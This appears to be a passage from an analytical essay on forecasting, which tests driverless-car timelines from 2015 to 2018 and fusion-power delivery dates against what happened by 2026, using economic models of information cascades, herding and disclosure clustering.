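The companies could all draw on the same real advance in image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples, in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labeling photographs. The program was allowed five guesses per photograph, and it got all five wrong on only about 15% of the photographs. The runner-up's error rate was about 26%. By 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%. A driverless car needs a similar skill to find pedestrians, signs and other vehicles in its camera images.

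The researchers had published their method, and carmakers that did not want to develop their own version could buy from the same few suppliers. Mobileye, for example, said that 25 carmakers used or would use its products. Ford bought SAIPS, a machine-vision company. The carmakers' optimism could therefore have grown at about the same time without their copying one another.

Gomes reported in *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google's Autonomous Cars* (July 2014) that experts thought it might take decades before automated cars could cope reliably with real traffic. One of them, the engineer Alberto Broggi, said in the article's Italian edition, *Se non ora quando* (2014), that understanding the context of an object is much harder than recognizing it. Human drivers pick up many social cues, and may even guess what another driver will do from the make and model of the car.

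A company also had to show that its car was safe. Steven Shladover, an engineer who had helped found a transport research program at Berkeley, calculated in *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* (Scientific American, June 2016) that American drivers had about one fatal crash per 3.3 million hours of driving. Testing a car against that record on the road would take hundreds of millions of miles, if not billions.

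By a rough calculation, even if Ford's test cars had no fatal crashes, they would need to drive about 10 million hours, or three times the human average between fatal crashes, before Ford could be 95% confident that they were no worse than human drivers. The 90 prototypes Ford planned to have in 2017 would need more than 12 years to do this, driving day and night. Injuries are easier to test for, because human drivers have an injury crash about once every 64,000 hours. The same 90 cars could pass that test in about three months, but a major software change might force Ford to start again.

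The public demonstrations were tiny compared with these numbers. In October 2015, a Toyota test car drove itself on a Tokyo freeway for about ten minutes, at up to 60 kilometers per hour. The company's chief safety technology officer acknowledged that the system was not ready for roads with pedestrians and cyclists (Kageyama, 2015, *Toyota shows self-driving technology being readied for 2020*). Two years later, GM's prototypes in San Francisco still had trouble with traffic cones and double-parked cars. A short demonstration can show that a car usually drives well, but not how it handles the rare situations on which its safety depends.

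Shladover thought Level 4 cars would arrive within a decade in limited settings, such as parking garages and well-mapped freeways. He did not expect Level 5 until 2075. If companies were all impressed by the progress in computer vision and all underestimated the rest of the work, they would have set dates that were too early without lying.

### Information cascades

Companies can also make the same mistake because they learn from each other. Two 1992 papers explain how this can happen even if everyone is rational: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

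In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Then 99 of them get private information favoring B, but the one whose information favors A happens to choose first. The second diner sees the first go into A and has equally good information favoring B. These cancel out, so the second diner follows the slight initial preference and also chooses A. The third diner learns nothing from the second's choice, so faces the same decision and chooses A too. All 100 end up in A, although 99 of them had information favoring B.

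A similar calculation applies to company announcements. Suppose driverless cars are equally likely to be near or far away, and ten firms decide in turn whether to announce an early date. Each firm has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and it can see what earlier firms decided but not their evidence.

The first firm follows its own evidence. If it announces, the odds that the cars are near become 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. The second firm also announces if its evidence agrees. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin. After a first announcement, the second firm therefore announces with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the cars are near, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if they are not. Its announcement multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.65, or about 1.3, to roughly 3 to 1.

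The third firm now announces an early date regardless of its own evidence, a situation called an information cascade. Evidence against an early date would only reduce the odds from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, which still favors announcing. Outsiders can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third announcement or any later one.

| Announcements | Odds in a cascade | Odds if every firm used only its own evidence |
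|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 to 1 | About 4,800 to 1 |

Someone who mistakes a cascade for ten independent judgments will be almost certain that the cars will arrive soon, when the right probability is about 75%. Even if the cars are actually far away, a long enough line of firms will end in a cascade of announcements that they will arrive soon about a quarter of the time.

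Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasized. In this example, if someone publishes evidence against an early date, and that evidence is as strong as one firm's private evidence, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 and the next firm will again follow its own evidence. One well-documented failure can therefore shift opinion in an industry more than the firms' apparent unanimity would suggest.

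The model is a simplification. Real companies choose which year to promise as well as whether to announce, and a precise year can reveal more of what they know. They can also hire each other's engineers and learn the reasons behind a rival's date.

### Safety in numbers for managers

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described another reason for herding in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Managers who care about being thought capable may follow others even when they have private evidence that the others are wrong. This reputational herding depends on capable managers tending to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. A manager who makes a mistake alone therefore looks incompetent, while one who makes the same mistake as everyone else may just have been unlucky.

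For example, suppose half of all managers are capable. Capable managers all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the others are just guessing. Two managers each say whether driverless cars are near, and observers assume that both are following their own evidence. Once the truth is known, observers estimate the chance that the first manager is capable as follows:

| First manager's forecast | Second manager agreed | Second manager disagreed |
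|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

The first manager looks better when another manager makes the same choice, especially if that choice is wrong. The estimate falls from 50% to 13% if the first manager is wrong alone, but hardly falls if both are wrong together. A car executive who privately doubted 2021 might still have found it the safest year to name. Rejecting the date would have been riskier, because if a rival succeeded, the executive would have to explain why the company had no driverless car.

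### Signs of herding

The matching dates alone are poor evidence of herding. BMW, Ford and Lyft all chose dates five years ahead in 2016, as Toyota had in 2015 when it chose 2020. People often pick five years because it is a round number. Toyota's date also fitted a Japanese government plan to have automated driving ready for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. Nissan had chosen 2020 in 2013, so it cannot have copied the announcements of 2016.

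The sudden changes of position are better evidence that competition mattered. Toyota had been working on the technology since the 1990s and used to warn that a driverless car was unrealistic, even dangerous. Ford had been modest in its claims, as MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* noted. Levin wrote in 2015 that Google had "lit a fire under the world's automakers", and Kageyama also described Google as pressuring the industry. Progress in machine vision was gradual, so it does not easily explain why companies that had long been cautious changed their public positions within a year. Washington explained Ford's timing as a way to win partners, not as a response to a technical result, which also suggests a role for competition.

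Some people inside the companies also had doubts. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said the industry was "not even close" to Level 5. Maarten Sierhuis, Nissan's head of research, thought fully self-driving cars would not arrive in the next five to ten years. Both comments come from press coverage copied into a post on a real-estate forum, *How Many American Cities Are Preparing For The Arrival of Self-Driving Cars*. They are consistent with the companies' official targets, which were for less than Level 5, but many people who heard those targets probably imagined something closer to Level 5.

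Journalists may have made the companies seem more united than they were. Shladover complained that marketers wrote deliberately vague publicity and reporters chose the most exciting interpretation, so expectations kept rising. Executives who read that their rivals were about to sell driverless cars could feel pressure to respond, even though the rivals had not quite promised to do so.

This evidence is less direct than the Microsoft self-evaluations that reached Judge Sporkin. It suggests that companies felt pressure to announce something, but not that any of them copied another's date.

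### What the investments showed

The companies also invested heavily in driverless cars. In January 2016 GM invested $500 million in Lyft. It then bought Cruise Automation, a driverless-car start-up, for an estimated $1 billion according to Insurance Journal, or more than that according to Vanian (2017). Ford and the Chinese internet company Baidu each put $75 million into Velodyne, which made laser sensors. In February 2017 Ford said it would invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, another start-up. A month later Intel agreed to buy its partner Mobileye for about $15.3 billion. These deals total about $18 billion, most of it from Intel.

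Uber also planned to buy up to 24,000 self-driving cars from Volvo between 2019 and 2021. This plan was weaker evidence than it sounds, because "up to 24,000" could mean very few.

Such spending makes it hard to believe that the companies were simply bluffing to keep out rivals. But they could have been serious about driverless cars without believing their own dates. GM's chief financial officer told investors that a robotaxi business could become bigger than its existing business. If success would be worth $30 billion to a company, spending $1 billion is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 3%. A company that privately expected to need until 2030 might have made the same purchase. Some investments would also be useful without driverless cars, since carmakers could use Mobileye's cameras and Velodyne's sensors to assist human drivers.

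Even a company that is sincere about its date can be wrong. Urmson later left Google to run Aurora, a driverless-car company. When his son was about to turn fifteen and a half, old enough for a learner's permit, an interviewer noted that companies had walked back many of their predictions of driverless fleets by 2020 and asked Urmson how he now saw the timeline. "I think none of us really understood just how hard this problem was," he replied, according to a transcript posted by Self Driving Cars 360.

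Some invented numbers show how little a forecaster gains from knowing that a company is sincere. Suppose half of the companies that announce a date believe it. Companies meet 20% of the dates they believe and 5% of the dates they do not, so a new announcement has a 12.5% chance of coming true. Now suppose that 80% of the sincere companies make a large investment, but only 20% of the others do. A company that invests has an 80% chance of being sincere, but the chance that its date is right rises only to 17%. Even if only sincere companies invested, that chance would be 20%.

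## Driverless cars, 2018–2026: the delays and the services that arrived

In 2019 the companies that had promised driverless cars began to admit that their dates were wrong. By the end of 2024 Ford, GM, Uber and Lyft had all stopped developing their own driverless taxis, but Waymo, the former Google project, was selling rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Both the promises and the later withdrawals misled people about when the technology would arrive.

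### The retreat

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept reclassifying her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The employee assigned to watch the road had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing for nine months.

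In April 2019 Jim Hackett, who had replaced Mark Fields as Ford's chief executive, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Ford kept its 2021 launch date but warned that the car would have limited uses. A year later it postponed the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic. In July 2019 Cruise, GM's driverless-car company, dropped its plan to start a taxi service that year and set no new date.

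Then companies began to give up their driverless-car units. Uber handed its unit to Chris Urmson's company, Aurora, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

Cruise lasted longest and got furthest. It started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

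### Why admissions come together

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) offers a theory of why bad news from different companies tends to arrive at the same time. It models a manager who wants a high share price and may have learned how well the firm is doing. The manager can disclose the truth or say nothing, and cannot retract a disclosure. Investors don't know whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

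Suppose a firm's driverless-car project is worth between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and half of all managers know what their own project is worth. Investors price a silent firm at the average project value across managers who don't know the value and managers who are hiding a low one, which is about $41 million. Managers who know their project is worth less than that stay silent.

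Now suppose that news about the whole industry is coming. It is more likely to be good if the firm's own project is good, so a project worth $70 million comes with a 70% chance of good news, one worth $45 million with a 45% chance, and so on. The manager cares equally about the share price before and after the news. If the manager of a $45 million project discloses its value now, the price is 45 in both periods. If the manager waits, the price is about 42 now. If the news is good, investors will then price a silent firm at about 60, and if it is bad, the manager can still disclose and get 45. Waiting lowers the price by about 3 now and raises it by about 7 later on average, so the manager waits.

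| | Price of a silent firm | Managers who disclose |
|---|---|---|
| No industry news expected | $41 million | Those with projects worth over $41 million |
| Industry news on its way | $42 million | Those with projects worth over $48 million |
| After bad industry news | $27 million | Those who had waited with projects worth $27–48 million |
| After good industry news | $60 million | None |

Bad news for the industry thus sets off a burst of disclosures. Managers who had been withholding disappointing results now reveal them because investors suspect something even worse. Good news has the opposite effect. It raises the share prices of silent firms above any value their managers could prove, so the managers stay silent. Acharya offers this as an explanation for why, in real markets, profit warnings cluster within an industry but good news does not.

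The retreat from driverless cars fits the model only in part. Hackett's admission was mild, since Ford still planned to launch in 2021, and investors may well have feared worse. It probably also made it easier for GM to admit its own delay three months later. But GM's deadline was only five months away by then, so it would soon have had to do so anyway. The Uber crash, the most obvious piece of bad public news, was not immediately followed by a series of admissions. Volvo was still repeating its 2021 target three months after the crash, and Ford waited more than a year.

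The later closures fit the model even less well, because they were spread over four years and closing a unit is a financial decision as well as a disclosure. The model also requires disclosures to be true, whereas the dates carmakers had already published were mostly non-binding claims that no one could verify at the time. A company's admission of a safety incident, such as those several AI companies made in 2026, might fit better, because an incident is a fact that the company either knows about or does not.

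The model gives forecasters a reason not to treat a burst of bad news as a sudden change in the technology, because the managers in the example knew the value of their projects all along. It also implies that clusters of good news need another explanation. If a public breakthrough makes silent companies look better, they have less reason to disclose their own progress, so clustered good news more likely reflects a shared advance, a race to be first or herding.

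### Reading too much into the retreat

In the spring of 2019, public predictions about driverless cars differed widely. Elon Musk predicted that in 2020 Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Urmson said that driverless cars would be integrated onto the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years."

In his May 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to both statements. He disagreed with Musk and correctly predicted that Tesla would have no truly autonomous taxis on December 31, 2020. From Urmson's estimate, he drew a conclusion about AGI. He reasoned that a machine with general human-level intelligence should be able to drive, so AGI would not arrive before driverless cars. If a leading enthusiast like Urmson thought those were 30 to 50 years away, AGI had to be at least that far off. Brooks thought it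 was much further, and he moved his own estimate from 2200 to 2300.

Urmson's fuller remarks were less gloomy. A reader replied to Brooks by quoting an interview from the month before, in which Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and then a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In another interview, Urmson had talked about tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Brooks answered that Urmson was clearly talking about Level 5, cars that can drive anywhere, and that the early services would operate only in limited areas. Brooks also expected cities to modify their roads for driverless cars.

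Waymo opened a driverless service to the public on ordinary streets in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year and a half after Urmson's interview. Urmson was right about small deployments but much too optimistic about tens of thousands of cars. Brooks may still be right about Level 5, which nobody has achieved. Anyone who took "30 to 50 years" as the wait for a driverless taxi was off by decades, because they confused the time until a technology first works with the time until it is everywhere.

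Driving is a lower bound on the difficulty of AGI only if AGI has to do physical tasks as well as people do. If the term covers only cognitive work, as it often does, an AI system could qualify without being able to drive. Evolution has made humans very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving, which relies on these abilities, could be as hard for a machine as science or engineering.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

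Waymo was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling its fleet in little more than two months.

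The best figures on rides come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires operators to report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides had fallen during the summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and the third-quarter total was 3% lower than the second-quarter total. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles without a passenger.

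No regulator publishes a national total of rides. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimates 4 million a month by assuming 1.4 million in the San Francisco area. This is probably too high, because Waymo gave only about 1.25 million rides a month in all of California in July and August. Scaling up California's September figure by fleet size gives a better estimate. About 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger cites. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was giving roughly 650,000 rides a week nationwide. The real number may be lower, since newer services tend to be less busy.

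Waymo aims to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. On this estimate, its weekly rides would have to grow by more than half in three months, so it looks likely to miss the target unless the new cars arrive quickly and attract passengers.

Tesla's service is newer and has changed much faster. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car and opened to the public without monitors in January 2026. Musk had planned to have 500 cars by the end of 2025. In June 2026 only about 20 were running unsupervised (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*), and Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis, compared with 577 from Waymo. By November 17 the state's register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos (IT之家, 2026, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*), although a forecaster looking at the June figures could reasonably have concluded that Tesla was stuck.

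However, a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Later that month the register included 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Similarly, Waymo had 1,321 cars on the Texas register in November, though Herger's September list shows only about 500 in its four Texas cities.

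Miles driven are harder to inflate, if every company counts the same thing. Tesla announced its first million miles without monitors in early September, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell whether this included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo had passed 200 million by August. Musk declared victory after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally (Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

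Zoox, which Amazon owns, began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a vehicle with no driver's controls. Herger (2026) reported in *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego* that a year later the company was testing in 12 American metropolitan areas, counting two it was about to enter. Testing in an area does not mean that Zoox offers a service there, and in the newest areas it was starting with converted Toyota Highlanders rather than the vehicle it used in Las Vegas.

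The Chinese operators are large too, although the available figures are older and come from the companies. Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, planned to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. A forecaster who followed only the American carmakers that made promises in 2016 would have missed most of the companies that ended up running driverless taxis.

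### Scoring the promises

How many of the promises made in 2015–2018 count as kept depends heavily on the scoring rule. A strict rule counts a promise as kept only if the company itself delivered what it described by the date it gave. A loose rule counts it as kept if any company was offering the public something similar, however limited, within two years of that date.

| Promise | Strict | Loose |
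|---|---|---|
| Google's project director: his son would not need a license, about 2019 | Missed | Missed |
| Toyota: automated highway driving, around 2020 | Missed | Met: Toyota sold a system in 2021, but the driver had to watch the road |
| Nissan: city driving without driver intervention, 2020 | Missed | Met: by Waymo's and Cruise's taxis |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye: Levels 3 to 5, 2021 | Missed | Met: at Level 3, by Honda and Mercedes |
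| Volvo: full autonomy on highways, 2021 | Missed | Missed: Level 3 cars worked only in slow traffic |
| Ford: driverless taxis without steering wheels, 2021 | Missed | Met: by Waymo, in small numbers and with steering wheels |
| Lyft: most rides in driverless cars, 2021 | Missed | Missed |
| Tesla: a coast-to-coast drive, 2017 | Missed | Missed |
| GM: large fleets of robotaxis, 2019 | Missed | Met: by Waymo, on a small scale in Phoenix's suburbs |

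The companies kept none of the nine promises on the strict reading and five on the loose one. Some of these verdicts are debatable. Toyota came closest to keeping its promise on the strict reading, since "around 2020" could include April 2021, but few people would call a car "automated" if its driver has to keep watching the road. The loose reading is generous to GM, which had promised far more than a small suburban service.

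An investor in Ford needed the strict score. The loose score was more useful to someone predicting when driverless taxis would exist, because it did not matter which company built them. Even so, the gap between first arrival and wide use was large. Tesla put the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, into passenger service in Austin in September 2026, nearly five years after Ford's date. Lyft's forecast was even further off. Lyft gave about 250 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, and Waymo's rides a year later, on the estimate above, would be about 3% of that.

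### Brooks's scorecard and Christiano's bets

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since, most recently in 2026. Many give the earliest year he thought something might happen. He expected a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pickup points and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2021. He expected similar services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and a service with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, no earlier than 2032.

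The first two dates were much more accurate than the carmakers'. The third looks too late, since Waymo's passengers already choose their pickup and drop-off points within its service areas. Brooks has argued in recent scorecards that the meaning of "self-driving" has shifted. In 2018 it meant that a car needed no human help once it knew its destination, but today's robotaxis have remote staff who sometimes guide them.

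According to California's data, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles and four times for every 100 rides. This reliance on remote help is a real limitation, but the service meets the three conditions Brooks set in 2019 for calling something an autonomous taxi: no safety driver in the car, a paying member of the public who picks the destination, and ordinary streets with human drivers on them. Passengers still cannot go everywhere a normal taxi would take them.

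In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride sharing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he talked to disagreed. He put the probability at 60% that April, 50–60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. He lost money on the forecast, and when the bets came due he thought only Phoenix had clearly come close to qualifying, and only since 2022. Readers pointed out that Cruise was also running in several cities, but with waiting lists or short hours that made it debatable whether the service was "available".

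Christiano doubts that the industry had been wildly overoptimistic. In 2016, the year BMW, Ford and Lyft all named 2021, almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on driverless cars said it seemed crazy. Three acquaintances are a tiny sample, but their views suggest that a forecaster could have learned more from talking privately with engineers than from several chief executives' dates.

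Christiano concluded that the gap between a "pretty good" system and one good enough to use was much bigger than an outsider would guess from test scores. He also concluded that he should have given expert skepticism more weight, because it reflected obstacles that experts knew about but could not easily put into words. He was less sure that unreliability would hold back other uses of AI as much. Driving demands constant vigilance and quick decisions, whereas a software engineer can test code before anyone relies on it.

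With hindsight, he would have given the ten cities a 30–40% chance. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the timing depended on things nobody could have predicted well, including a pandemic that hurt ride-hailing.

Christiano was asked for a new forecast in July 2023. His median was that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities in two and a half years, around January 2026. Waymo had passed that mark by September 2026, so he was off by eight months at most. His median was a year later for a stricter version, in which the cars could handle more than half of all commutes in each city. That September, Waymo served about 50 of Houston's more than 600 square miles.

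## Fusion power: delivery dates and the need for investors

Most fusion companies have no other business to fund their work, unlike Google and General Motors, which could pay for driverless cars out of other profits. They want to make electricity from fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Nobody has yet sold electricity made this way, so these companies depend on investors' money, and a delivery date is a large part of what they offer in return. Their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, has surveyed them about dates every year since 2021. Forecasters can use the surveys to track how the industry's expectations change as the dates get closer.

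### What net energy gain means

In 2022, the National Ignition Facility, an American government laboratory, fired 192 lasers at a small target containing fusion fuel. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules of energy, compared with about 2 megajoules in the laser light that reached the target. Physicists call the ratio of the first number to the second Q, and a Q above 1 is a net energy gain. In this experiment, Q was about 1.5.

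However, the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), so the fusion energy was less than 1% of the electricity used. A power plant would also lose more than half of the fusion energy when converting heat into electricity. If it converted 40%, it would need 1,055 megajoules of fusion energy to generate 422 megajoules of electricity, or 335 times what the experiment produced.

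The laboratory built its lasers for research, and a commercial plant would use more efficient ones, but any plant needs a Q well above 1. If half of the electricity a plant uses for heating reaches the fuel, and the plant turns 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, it breaks even at a Q of 5, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1. Pumps and cooling raise the requirement further. Engineers say a plant has reached net electricity, or engineering gain, when the whole plant makes more electricity than it uses.

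Even net electricity is hard to sell if it comes in short bursts. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in France, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. A commercial plant must run for long periods and withstand intense radiation. Many designs also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the plant would have to make itself. Researchers have so far bred tritium only in laboratories. A company that promises "fusion" by 2030 could mean any of these achievements, and they may be decades apart.

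### What the companies expect

The Fusion Industry Association asks companies about the industry as a whole ("When will the first fusion plant deliver electricity to the grid?") and about their own plans ("When do you anticipate your company will deliver power to the grid?").

| Survey | Companies surveyed | First plant by 2035 | First plant by 2040 | Own company by 2035 | Own company by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
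| 2021 | 23 | – | 83% | – | – |
| 2022 | 33 | 18 companies | 93% | – | – |
| 2023 | 43 | 63% of 40 | 88% | 63% of 30 | 83% |
| 2024 | 45 | 70% of 37 | 89% | 71% of 35 | 89% |
| 2025 | 53 | 53% of 45 | 84% | 76% of 41 | 90% |
| 2026 | 56 | – | 71% | – | – |

The 2021 figure comes from the Fusion Industry Association's presentation *The FIA* (2021), and Nuclear Engineering International (2022) reported the next year's rise to 93%. The Fusion Industry Association (2023) counted 25 companies that expected a first plant before 2035, up from 18, and attributed part of the increase to a higher response rate. The other 2023 figures come from *The Global Fusion Industry*, a slide deck by Andrew Holland, the association's chief executive.

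The association wrote in *The global fusion industry in 2024* (2024), "We have not seen timelines slip." A year later, the share of companies expecting a first plant by 2035 had fallen from 70% to 53%, according to the charts in *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025). The association asked the same question in both years and offered the same ranges of years as answers, so a change in wording cannot explain the fall.

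The group of companies that answered did change. The number choosing 2035 or earlier fell only from 26 to 24, while the number choosing a later date rose from 11 to 21. If nobody had changed their mind and all eight additional answers had been for later dates, the share choosing 2035 or earlier would have been 58%. New respondents could therefore account for most of the fall, but at least two of the companies that first chose 2035 or earlier must have switched to a later date or not answered again. Because the numbers are small, two random samples of this size from the same population would differ by this much about 12% of the time.

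Over the same year, companies became slightly more optimistic about themselves. In 2025, 31 companies expected to deliver power by 2035, but only 24 expected any company to do so. Since no company can deliver power before the first plant does, some answers seem to contradict each other. The association attributes differences between its charts to different companies answering each question. Eight of the 53 companies skipped the question about the first plant, so this explanation is possible, but only if at least seven of them were among the 31.

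It seems more likely that some companies gave a target when asked about themselves and a forecast when asked about the industry. The association publishes each company's date for a pilot plant beside its name and funding, where investors can read it. In 2024, for example, Acceleron Fusion listed 2032, although it had ten employees and had raised $5.2 million. The association reports opinions about the first plant only as totals, so a company has less reason to make that answer impressive. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the industry question and check which question a news story is about. Nuclear Engineering International (2025) described the 53% and 84% as companies "targeting" those years, but the companies were predicting when the first plant, whoever built it, would deliver power.

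*Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Physics World, 2026) reports that 71% of companies in the July 2026 survey expected the first plant to deliver "commercial electricity by the 2030s". The share expecting power in "the 2030s or before" was 83% in 2021, and 71% is the lowest in six surveys. The article concludes that confidence has grown since 2021, but the figure Physics World (2021) gave for that year, over two-thirds, left out companies that expected power before the 2030s. The word "commercial" may explain some of the drop, if companies took it to exclude a pilot plant that sells a little power at a loss.

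SolarQuarter's *Private Fusion Industry Reaches $14.24 Billion Investment Milestone* (2026) reports that 28 companies expected to have a pilot plant running between 2030 and 2035, but only 16 expected to achieve engineering gain in those years. Some of the pilot plants may therefore use more electricity than they make, which is another reason to be careful with the term "pilot plant".

### Helion's 2028

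Helion Energy, a company in Washington state backed by Sam Altman, set earlier dates than almost all of its competitors.

| When | What Helion expected | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Polaris, a prototype, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024 | $500 million |
| 2023 | A first commercial plant would supply Microsoft by 2028 | – |
| 2025 | The plant, Orion, was on track to supply Microsoft by 2028, with at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up | $425 million |
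| 2026 | Orion would "begin initial operations in 2028" | $500 million |

The last change got little attention until September, when *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported it. Helion had removed a prediction from its website that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028, and it did not define "initial operations". Its public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, had told a conference that summer that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Full power would not come before 2029 or 2030. According to Siebens, the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying electricity.

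Helion also changed its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine can do while using far more electricity than it makes. The company explained that the industry had not defined net electricity well, although developers commonly use the term.

Helion thus kept the year 2028 but reduced what it promised for that year. A forecaster who recorded only the date would find no slippage, so it is important to save the original wording too. The change to Orion's schedule is smaller than it might look, since the website had already mentioned, before 2026, a ramp-up period. The change to Polaris is more serious, because net electricity was the result that would have shown the method works.

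The Microsoft contract is weaker evidence than it may seem. The buyer in a power purchase agreement usually pays only for the electricity it receives, so Microsoft risked little by signing. Helion's signing shows confidence in the date only if missing it would be expensive, and the size of any penalty is not public.

Two physicists published doubts about Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas argued that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's ions would probably not stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design assumes. Helion replied that it can recover electrical energy before the ions cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Outsiders will find it hard to judge this reply, because Helion generally shares much less about its research than its competitors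 do.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Neuhauser's article. A week later, Helion added $35 million to a $465 million round from June, according to Stiffler (2026), *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. As with the carmakers' investments, this does not mean that the investors believed the delivery date.

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of research at MIT, has raised more money than any other fusion company. It had raised about $3 billion by the 2026 survey, and announced another $1 billion on July 30, as Proctor (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

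CFS is building SPARC, an experimental tokamak, which is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot fuel in place with magnets. In 2020, its scientists and their academic partners published the physics behind the design in peer-reviewed papers. In Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), an article on the company's blog, chief science officer Brandon Sorbom recalls that the experts who looked at SPARC were concerned only about whether CFS could build the magnets.

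Stronger magnets allow a much smaller machine because, other things being equal, the fusion power from each cubic meter of fuel rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's magnets can reach 12.2 tesla, 2.3 times ITER's 5.3, which allows about 28 times the power per cubic meter. CFS tested a large prototype magnet in 2021 and a second type in 2024. By August 2026, it had tested 13 of the magnets it was making for SPARC itself.

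These tests were demonstrations that settled the question the experts had thought most doubtful. A $1.8 billion funding round followed the first test. Helion has asked investors to rely more on its own account of its physics.

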